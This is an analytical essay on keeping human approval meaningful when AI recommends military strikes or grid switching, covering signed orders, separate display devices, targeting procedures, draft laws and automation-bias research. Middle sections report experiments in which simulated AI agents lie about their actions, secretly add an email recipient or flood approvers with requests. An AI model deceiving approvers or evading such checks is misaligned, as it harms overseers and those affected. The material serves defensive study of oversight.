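Like other forms of pre-authorisation, a policy engine works well when separate instruments can measure what makes an action acceptable. Such instruments can measure the load on a power line, but they cannot determine whether a shape in a video is a rocket launcher.

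Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, make a similar distinction. A program can check definitively whether an action follows the rules, but whether the action is what the person wanted has no definite answer, even afterwards, because nobody can observe the person's intention directly. They therefore object to the name of "Verifiable Intent", a payment standard from Mastercard and Google, but accept that its cryptography is sound. They propose that systems report a pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action matches the intention. This favours keys that people hold for strikes, where matching the intention matters most.

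### A valid signature on the wrong order

A signature made with a person's key proves only that the person's device signed. In February 2025, thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after authorised signers used their genuine keys to sign a transaction that was not the one shown on their screens. Requiring more signatures gives little protection against this kind of attack if every signer relies on the same false display. Gong and colleagues concede that their own records, which can show that somebody approved a payment, can't establish that the approver understood it.

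One response is to give approvers a separate device with its own screen. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proved that some such device, or an equivalent like a visit to a bank branch, is necessary. If everything a person sends to the equipment passes through a computer that the AI controls, the AI can send whatever the person could have sent, and the equipment cannot tell the difference.

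Many familiar devices fail the test set by Breckenridge and colleagues. A security key with a button and no screen will sign whatever the computer gives it, because pressing the button conveys only "yes". Apart from their own phone app, the researchers identified only three kinds of suitable device. One is the hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen and buttons that people use to protect cryptocurrency, and even this needs a special app. Their prototype, Countersign, runs on a hardware wallet or a phone. Its core has about 1,000 lines of code for the service and 150 for each type of device, few enough for people to examine thoroughly. The phone version is weaker because it relies on the phone's operating system to show the right text.

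Countersign also guards against a tired officer letting the AI give approvals. The key can't leave the device, and each signature needs a fingerprint or a physical button press. The officer could still build a machine to press the button, a possibility that Breckenridge and colleagues set aside, but could hardly claim to have bypassed the check unknowingly.

A second channel, such as a code sent by text message, is cheaper but does little good unless it carries the content of the action. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an AI that lies about what it is doing and an approver who compares what the screen shows with the task. Attacks succeeded 54 percent of the time with a one-time code, the same as when the AI wrote the approval request itself, and 3 percent of the time with a display built from the actual request. European payment rules already require the code to be tied to the amount and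 the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either cancels the code. For the strike, the commander could read the coordinates over the radio to someone who has the drone's copy of the order.

In the same experiments, a second device had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy display on the AI's own computer. But the simulated attackers never took over that display, so the result is weak evidence about cases like Bybit. The argument for a separate device comes from the proof and the theft.

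Even an accurate screen is useless if it shows only a hash, so it must also show the action in a form people can read. In one test, Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models approve or refuse an AI agent's request to email a report. A user had asked for the email, but the agent had secretly added a second recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw every recipient. Across all the attacks, the share the models caught rose from 30 to 98 percent. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

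Simulated approvers let through more attacks when the display omitted details or included the AI's explanation. With honest descriptions, an approver who saw only the payee and the amount let through 20 percent of attacks, compared with 6 percent for one who saw the full request. For an approver who believed the AI's explanation, adding it to the full display raised the share of successful attacks from 5 to 54 percent, which made the display no better than the AI's own description. A strike display should probably withhold the AI's reasons, at least until the approver has looked at the order itself.

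None of these approvers was a person, so the percentages don't estimate how officers would behave. A strike order is also harder to check than an email, because the commander can read "4283170" without knowing whether it marks a farm or a clinic. The device could plot the point on a map, but then the approval depends on the map and the software that draws it, which is far more than a few hundred lines of code. I would be surprised if a military accepted bare numbers, so the map should at least come from a different supplier than the targeting software.

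Attacks in which the AI sent one request after another also succeeded against a simulated person 45 to 60 percent of the time, despite limits on how many requests could wait at once.

### Lost keys and lost contact

People lose devices, and a secure key is hard to replace. Countersign offers no backup, because the AI might obtain a key that its owner can copy. An owner who loses a key has to register a new one. Under two-of-three approval, a unit can keep working in the meantime, but an impostor, or the AI, could add a key of its own during registration. For a person's first key, Kodathala and colleagues require a one-time code delivered by another route. In the field, this might mean an officer carrying the new device to the unit by hand.

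If the enemy captures a device, headquarters has to tell every drone to stop accepting the device's key, and a drone that is out of contact won't get the message. The twenty-minute limit on the order doesn't help, since anyone with a working key can sign a new order with a new time. The key therefore needs its own time limit, which crews could set by loading the day's public keys before take-off, so that a captured device could no longer sign valid orders by the next morning.

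Someone may try to cancel an approved order just as the grant is being used. Under the rules that Wu and colleagues propose, whichever takes effect first stands and the other fails. This prevents confusion in the records, but it can't recall a bomb that has already been released.

Signatures otherwise suit a drone that has lost contact, because it can check them alone using the public keys, a clock and a record of the order numbers it has used. Two drones that can't talk to each other might both accept the same order, so the order names drone 12. The clock is a greater risk if it relies on satellite signals, because an enemy who can fake them could make an expired order valid again. The approvers' devices may still need a connection. Countersign's phone version relies on Google's or Apple's servers to verify the phone, and on Android it repeats this check for every approval. The hardware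 wallet needs its manufacturer's certificate only at the start.

If the commander will be out of reach, someone has to sign in advance. In Weng and colleagues' scheme, a person approves a whole procedure with one signature. Each step contains the hash of the next, and the person signs the hash of the first step together with the number of steps. Changing, removing or swapping any step breaks the chain. A controller releases one step at a time, and the AI can act only within the limits written into that step.

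Checking a complete five-step procedure took less than 1.2 milliseconds. The signed procedure cut the success rate of planted instructions from 69 percent to zero with two of the four AI models tested. One of those two, DeepSeek-Chat, then completed 75 percent of ordinary tasks, down from 83 percent. Jobs took about 18 times as long under attack, because the AI kept proposing forbidden actions and having to plan again.

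Weng and colleagues intend this for standard office procedures and exclude open-ended work. A commander could use it to sign a step such as "search this valley, attack a launcher at either of these two positions before 16:00, return". But if the step allowed any launcher anywhere in the valley, the signature would cover almost nothing the commander had considered, and the AI would be choosing the target.

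Refusing an action can also do harm when a job is half finished. Bhatia and Neuman describe an AI assistant that pays a deposit on a flat, then is rightly stopped by a security check from handing over excessive personal data. The application fails and the tenant loses the deposit. The consequences can be worse on a power grid. If a switching plan takes one line out of service before bringing another in, and the equipment rejects the second step because a signature has expired, the network is left weaker than before the work began. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the corrective action to the permission itself, so the operator would sign the steps for undoing the plan along with the plan.

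Gong and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a manual procedure, with its own approvers and records, for when the checking system is down. Without one, control room operators will still find a way to open a breaker in an emergency, probably by using someone's old password.

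## Approval procedures and the rules behind them

Two valid signatures on a strike order prove that two devices signed it. Procedures determine who carries those devices, what other people must check first, and who can refuse. Armed forces and grid companies relied on such procedures long before they had AI, and software can now do part of the work at almost every step.

### Five steps to a strike

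US procedure has five steps between seeing the launcher beside the farm building on drone video and bombing it. An analyst *nominates* the launcher by assembling the evidence and proposing it as a target. Other staff *validate* it by checking the intelligence, asking whether destroying the launcher would serve the commander's objectives, and comparing the proposal with the law of war, the rules of engagement (the operation's own limits on force) and a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools. A trained officer then estimates the *collateral damage*, the harm to civilians and their property. A military lawyer reviews the file, and the commander approves or refuses the strike.

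These steps separate advice from action only if people are disciplined about following them, as is also true of the commander's control over the bomb's release. The legal review is the weakest step because, in American practice, lawyers only advise the commander, who makes the decision.

Armed forces are quickly adopting AI to help choose targets, decide how much force to use and judge the likely civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks. Those decisions cover most of the first three steps. Less is publicly known about the use of AI in legal review, but the lawyer may well read a file that software has partly written.

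| Step | Who is responsible | What software can supply | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Analyst | Detection, matching and ranking of candidates | The choice to put a target forward |
| Validation | Other intelligence and planning staff | Comparison with other reports and the no-strike list | The people, but often not the data |
| Collateral damage estimate | Trained estimator | Weapon effects and a count of people nearby | The limit on acceptable harm, which a higher command sets |
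| Legal review | Military lawyer | A summary of the evidence | Legal judgement |
| Approval | Commander | Ranked options | Authority and responsibility |

The five people remain much more independent as checks than the information they rely on, because one wrong label from the image-recognition model can reach all of them.

The collateral damage estimate needs particular care because it can determine who has to approve the strike. The US method, set out in a 2012 Joint Staff instruction, has five levels. The officer begins with simple questions, such as whether any civilian building lies within reach of the weapon's effects, and moves to the next level only if the risk is still too high. The fifth level produces an estimate of casualties. If that estimate exceeds a limit set for the operation, the decision goes to a more senior commander.

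Suppose the limit is five civilian casualties, and a model counts the people near the launcher from their phone signals. It misses 30 percent of them, perhaps because small children don't carry phones. A strike that would really harm seven people gets an estimate of 4.9, so the local commander may approve it. The same happens to every strike with a true figure between 5 and

5 / 0.7 ≈ 7.1

The software's error has changed who approves the strike, even though nobody skipped a step. An estimator could catch the error by checking the number of people against a separate source, such as a census or someone who knows the village. The higher command could also review a random sample of the strikes that fell just under the limit.

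AI also reduces the number of people involved. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps with the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. A team of 20 did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Many of the other 1,980 were presumably moving data rather than checking it, and an army has no reason to restore those jobs. But if 20 people work around the clock in three shifts, only about seven are on duty at any time. A unit that small can keep all five steps on its organisation chart while the same two or three people carry them out.

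In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described what such a unit might lose. Conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, and their disagreements act as checks and balances. AI may take the same factors into account, Clark said, but it's almost impossible to see how it reached its decision. Software may also discount a reason for doubting a target without leaving any record of it, whereas a planner with the same doubt could raise it in a meeting.

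### Switching orders and the repeat-back

Planned work on a power grid follows a *switching order*, a written sequence of devices to open or close. One person typically writes the order and another checks it against a diagram of the network. The control-room operator then issues the steps to a worker at the substation, who carries out each one and reports back.

Spoken orders use *three-part communication*. The operator gives the instruction, the worker repeats it, and the operator confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. The worker can use different words as long as the content is the same. COM-002, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the continent's main grids, requires this exchange. During an emergency, an operator who skips it breaks the standard. For ordinary conditions, companies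 must write their own protocols, train staff in them and assess at least once a year whether staff follow them.

The repeat-back checks that the worker heard the instruction the operator gave, much as comparing hashes checks that a signed order hasn't changed. Suppose a worker mishears one instruction in 200 and the operator notices nine in ten of the wrong repetitions. The worker then acts on a misheard instruction once in 2,000 instructions. But if software recommended the wrong breaker and the operator accepted it, the worker will repeat the instruction correctly and the operator will confirm it.

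The worker standing in front of the equipment is the better protection against that mistake, because the worker has information that hasn't gone through the recommending program. A worker can read the label on the breaker, notice a colleague's ladder and ask why anyone wants to disconnect the clinic.

NERC's definition of an *operating instruction* separates advice from orders more clearly than most military rules do. It covers commands by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of part of the grid, and explicitly excludes discussion of general information or possible options. A program's recommendation to open a breaker therefore has no authority until an operator issues it as an instruction. NERC also requires the organisations that run the main grid to staff their real-time control positions with certified operators, and software can't hold the certificate.

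Read literally, the same definition doesn't count a command that software sends straight to a breaker as an operating instruction, because no operating personnel issued it. The rule about repeating instructions covers exchanges between people, so it wouldn't apply either. Even when an operator does decide, as in the earlier example of the overloaded line, the operator opens the breaker from a screen and nobody repeats anything.

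Control-room software can already draft a switching sequence and simulate its effects, which removes tedious work and probably some mistakes. Advice stays separate from authority if another qualified person still checks the draft against a diagram and the worker still hears the order from a person who can answer questions. A company could extend this separation to remote switching by having the operator read each AI-recommended command aloud to a colleague, who would check the network diagram before the operator confirmed. This would take perhaps half a minute, which is acceptable for a line at 112 percent of its rating but too slow for a short circuit.

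### What "appropriate" leaves open

Under Directive 3000.09, the basis of American policy on autonomous weapons, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term. It wrote that human judgement required broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who sends a swarm into a valley to destroy rocket launchers might have exercised enough judgement without seeing any particular launcher.

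The directive is more specific about the machine, which must undergo realistic testing. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt for more input. Senior Pentagon officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research organisation, counts a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable AI measures in the 2026 defence act.

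Those requirements leave designers to decide nearly everything that makes a break point work. They don't specify whether an approval covers one target or fifty, whether it expires, or whether a crew can turn off the approval step in a menu. A hardware lock and a line in the operator's manual could both support a claim of appropriate judgement.

The policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the memorandum's main purpose was to speed up adoption by the military and security agencies. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No replacement seems to have been made public by then, and Horowitz and Kahn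 were still discussing the 2023 version in their October article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong, because the directive also provides for fully autonomous weapons. The official may have been describing how American forces behave in practice. If so, their practice is stricter than the directive requires, and a commander could relax it without a change to the directive.

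A second document, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, has caused more alarm. The doctrine guides how staffs choose and attack targets, and Bloomberg reported the revision on 25 June 2026. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on the blog of the technology company SoftwareSeni, the Pentagon approved the revision in April without announcing it and has not released the text. The public therefore knows it through Bloomberg's report and other outlets' summaries of that report, and those summaries differ on an important point.

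SoftwareSeni says commanders have already stopped approving each attack in advance and instead monitor attacks that AI initiates, which they can veto, sometimes within seconds. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary from the Russian state news agency, says humans initiate actions under the current rules. It says the doctrine envisions a possible later move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, because of the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries. A Russian state outlet has little reason to make the Pentagon look more cautious than it is, so this milder version is probably closer to the doctrine's text. The Joint Staff, which advises the military's top leadership, replied that the changes came from years of study and lessons learned.

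Even the milder version could remove the break point. "Human control" might mean that the AI starts an attack and a person can only stop it, which is the same arrangement as the sixty-second timeout on the grid. It might also mean that the AI prepares the attack and waits for a person to approve it. Without the text, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell which of these opposite designs its planners have in mind.

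In March, a month before the doctrine's approval, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, wrote that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, made a similar point in an interview with the military news site Task & Purpose. He distinguished AI that supports the *kill chain* (the sequence from finding a target to attacking it) from AI that controls it. Most officers would probably accept that distinction, but it is hard to write down in a form that an inspector could check on a particular system.

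### Two drafts of a defence act

Congress tried to do this in 2026 through the annual defence act. The House and Senate began with quite different drafts.

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as a subcommittee drafted it in May, would make the Pentagon update its policies within a year. The section covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as well as AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Its examples are operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and recommending an attack. Clark called the extension to such AI a "big change". The directive now applies to a guided bomb but not to the program that chose its target, and the section would end that arrangement.

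The House draft specifies little of what the new policy must contain. The Pentagon would have to sort systems by autonomy, human involvement and consequences, then set "appropriate" requirements for approval, testing, overrides and records. Those requirements must also be "combat-effective" and "operationally responsive". A policy requiring separate authorisation for every strike would meet these terms, and so might one that gave the operator ten seconds to object.

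The one-year deadline is slow compared with the goal in section 1512 of the same draft, which is to get new AI models onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Several generations of models could reach those platforms before the policy is finished, and section 1513 wouldn't require the military to suspend anything in the meantime. But the Pentagon would have to report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

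According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's more detailed text would require systems to allow human supervision, include ways for people to intervene or stop them, fall back safely to manual control, give controllers adequate data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

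| | House draft, section 1513 | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Orders the Pentagon to write a new policy within a year | Writes requirements into law |
| AI that only recommends targets | Covers it explicitly | Covers military AI, including attack planning |
| Human role | "Appropriate" requirements, for the Pentagon to define | Supervision, intervention and "ultimate human responsibility" |
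| Nuclear weapons | No clause in this section | Bans AI from the decision to launch or detonate |
| Records | Auditability, and reports twice a year | Data and logic of target selection, and a repository of incidents |

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) described the Senate text as essentially banning AI from applying lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement, but NOTUS noted that the text never explains what that judgement would look like. The Senate's list describes features of the machine. A drone that attacks unless somebody presses "stop" could have all of them, because a person can supervise it, intervene and read the records afterwards.

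The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" has the same weakness. Much of the surrounding language came from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which defines the phrase as a human "ability." People can have an ability without using it. To create a break point, a law would have to require a human act, such as approving a named target, and prevent the weapon from acting until that happens.

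A separate proposal, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), would have made the Pentagon write rules on the chain of command and name accountable individuals for each system. It covers weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. A program running in a headquarters far from any weapon could fall outside the bill, because someone would have to show that it was part of a weapon system. The House draft avoids this dispute because its coverage depends on the software's purpose.

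The Senate text's firmest clause would categorically prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is stronger than section 1638, which states what AI "should not" do. Both provisions focus on the final decision. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so AI could still help choose the targets in the options a president sees.

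Much would also depend on enforcement. The Senate committee wanted the Pentagon's office for operational testing to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Negotiators released a joint text of the US defense bill on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said it was based on the committee's own June bill and the one the House passed on 22 July. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported the next day that it omits limits on the war with Iran. The text was still a bill at that point, and the committee did not say in its brief announcement which AI clauses survived.

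### A supplier's refusal

For a short time, a private contract contained a plainer limit than any of these drafts. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, sold AI to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

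A contract term has an unusual strength as a barrier because the officers who want the speed didn't write it and can't waive it in the field. The supplier may also understand its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. But the term covers only that supplier's product, so the military can get around it by buying another model. The supplier may not know what happens on a classified network, and its main remedy is to withdraw, which could leave a unit without software it needs.

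The term also didn't cover most of the ways advice can become an order. Claude reportedly helped plan strikes in the Iran campaign, where people formally approved the targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't apply to a commander who approves whatever the model recommends.

One reasonable objection to letting companies set such limits is that voters can remove a government but not a software supplier, and a company that can veto one military use might later veto another for worse reasons. Hegseth's rule avoids this by leaving the limits to the law. The limits are then only as strict as the law, which currently adds very little to the general law of war for AI that recommends targets.

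### Rules outside the United States

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy allows this to mean real-time supervision or pre-authorisation, in which people set limits in advance. A British weapon could therefore meet the standard without anyone approving the attack when it happens. JSP 936, a ministry directive from 2024, covers defence AI more broadly, including software that only advises. It requires teams to assign responsibility and manage risks throughout a system's life, but lets them decide what form any approval takes.

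NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The most relevant is *governability*, which calls for appropriate interaction between humans and machines and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An off switch is useful, but it doesn't separate AI advice from the authority to act. NATO's members apply the principles through their own national rules, so two allies in one headquarters may require different approvals for the same strike.

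According to an essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard. Yet a commander may have ninety seconds to take responsibility for a recommendation from software that the commander didn't build and can't fully audit. The essay also argues that a coalition partner's targeting standard doesn't replace Australia's, because the Australian commander answers to Australian law. That principle may be hard to apply if the shared platform accepts an approval in the partner's format.

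The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI system used only with a military launcher is therefore exempt, though one used with a grid circuit breaker may be covered. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running certain infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A program that detects dangerous overloads could qualify as high-risk, but one that only recommends cheaper switching arrangements may not.

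Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Like the Senate text, these requirements mostly concern what people are able to do. The article requires separate authorisation before action only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. Although the drafters evidently knew how to write such a requirement, they did not include one for operating a circuit breaker.

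These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for this category of system.

Governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to the Science Diplomat's report *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts keep to the working description of autonomous weapons from the earlier talks, the rules will not cover decision support. Human Rights Watch wrote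 its briefing for informal UN exchanges that deal with military AI more widely, so those exchanges may be a better place to discuss target lists.

### Binding rules or commanders' discretion

The case for discretion begins with the differences between situations. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and if its crew had to approve every interceptor, the delay could let a missile through and sink the ship. A staff planning tomorrow's strike on a launcher has time for five separate checks. A commander on the spot knows which situation applies, is responsible for the result, and can demand more checks than the policy requires.

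Technology also changes faster than law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy may be outdated six months after adoption, and that the United States has to respond to whatever its adversaries introduce. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight". But he worries that the government will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves, and that the military will miss opportunities as a result.

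Supporters of binding rules reply that the organisation with the discretion is the same one that wants the speed. If Blair's story about the eight zeros is true, that is how every missile can have a lock that doesn't protect it. A president can order a Pentagon directive rewritten in 90 days without a vote, while changing a statute requires Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, adds that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful human control over the Pentagon's AI, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers in October to put robust limits into the 2027 act.

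Horowitz's position falls between the two. He told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about a new version of the directive, because the military will want weapons that work reliably. But he thought Congress could help by requiring in law that humans make the decision to use force. His second point is more convincing than his first, because a weapon can reliably hit whatever its software selects and still have no break point.

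Rounds's argument about speed is a good reason not to write today's models or test scores into law, but it is a much weaker argument against rules about the structure around the model. Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor date from 1972 and still apply to modern software. Congress could require that a program which recommends targets never hold credentials that a weapon accepts, that each approval name its target and expire, and that the records distinguish the software's actions from the operator's. These rules would not need revising when a better model arrived. If the Pentagon begins installing new models within 30 days of release, a fixed gate becomes more useful, because it may be the only part of the system that anyone has had time to test thoroughly.

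Under such rules, commanders would still decide how much evidence a target needs, which officer may approve it, and when to refuse. They could no longer treat an AI recommendation as approval in itself.

A ship under missile attack would need an exception, and exceptions tend to grow. The current directive already has one for supervised defences against incoming attacks, and a drone unit that keeps losing its radio link would soon ask for another. A law could require each use outside missile defence to have a senior officer's signature, a time limit and a record that the unit can't edit. The Pentagon could include the number of exceptions in the twice-yearly reports that the House draft would require, so Congress would notice if they became routine.

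## Whether human approval is a real decision

Even if a law required a named approver for every strike, and signed orders made that requirement impossible to skip, the approver might still authorize every strike. Critics say this usually happens, because the approver sees only what the system shows, has little time to review it, and rarely finds grounds to refuse. If so, wrong targets are approved as easily as right ones, and the requirement shifts blame without changing which targets are hit. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in its UN briefing, adding that opaque software that replaces legal judgement with statistics erodes a commander's ability to apply the law.

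Much of this dispute is about c, the share of wrong recommendations that the approver refuses. If the software mistakes 100 farm trucks for rocket launchers and recommends them as targets, an approver with a c of 0.9 lets through 10, while one with a c of 0.05 lets through 95. The critics think c is close to zero. Armed forces don't usually publish figures that would settle this, so the evidence has to come from experiments on other people, accidents, and what officials have told reporters.

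### How readily people follow a machine

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Most earlier experiments on automation bias used small American samples and civilian tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants practised telling their own country's aircraft from an adversary's. Then, in each of ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft with some or all of its features hidden. In most rounds an adviser then offered an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The experimenters described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI,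 and as either extensively tested or still in training. They also chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it would have matched their first answer about half the time, leaving no reason to switch. If nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants switched in about 46 percent of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them.

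In the practice round, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who can't do a task lose little by deferring. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched their answers on AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. With other factors held constant, the predicted switching rate was highest, at 25 percent, for people with a middling background in AI, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most.

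Participants also deferred to human advisers. When the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and training, participants switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI. A commander who replaced the software with a confident junior officer might therefore have much the same problem.

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. But trained operators would surely score above 2.65 out of five, and nobody in the survey was under fire. The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while a commander often sees the recommendation first, so the experiment may understate how much advice can influence people.

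A newer experiment on online fact-checking points partly the other way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. But participants also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. An approver could therefore undervalue good advice and still fail to examine bad advice. The second fault is worse in targeting, because a wrong label can come with a high confidence score.

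Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. This is sensible for fact-checking, where somebody can correct a mistake the next day. In a strike system, the weapon would act on every confident mistake without a person reviewing it first.

Training people about AI doesn't reliably stop them from following its bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with language model suggestions they were free to ignore. The experimenters put errors into three of the six suggestions for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others. The trial was small, but the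 doctors were experts working in their own field.

### One minute, or twenty seconds

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because of a habit of defaulting to the automatic settings.

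The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss supports the critics on nearly every point. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet's identification equipment wasn't answering the battery's signals, so the operators saw nothing on the screen to make them doubt the classification. They had about a minute to act, and their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. But the inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Waiting briefly would have given them better information without any new equipment, but they believed a missile was heading for them.

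In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. The officers said it flagged as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and the army relied on it after a sample check suggested it was right about 90 percent of the time. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

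One person spending twenty seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At thirty minutes each, the list would take 18,500 hours. The twenty-second check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but it would miss the most important error, a man wrongly marked as a militant.

The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under the law. This account may contradict the anonymous officers' account less than it appears to, because an army can require an independent examination while staff on a busy shift only glance at each target. Outsiders can't question the officers, so the best evidence would be the approval times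 in the army's logs.

### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to help it hit 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic. The average interval between targets was

96 × 60 / 2,000 = 2.88 minutes

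Suppose that each target needed thirty minutes of review. The work would come to 1,000 hours, and fitting it into 96 hours would take

1,000 / 96 ≈ 10.4

reviewers working without pause, or a little over thirty people in eight-hour shifts. The first day was busier. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts it at more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which would have kept 21 reviewers constantly occupied.

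The average of 2.9 minutes per target doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one. Several teams could have worked in parallel, each taking half an hour or more per target. Staff may also have examined many of the fixed sites weeks or years earlier, as deliberate targeting is meant to allow. But some approvals may have taken ten seconds. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the degree of human oversight of the AI functions remained unclear.

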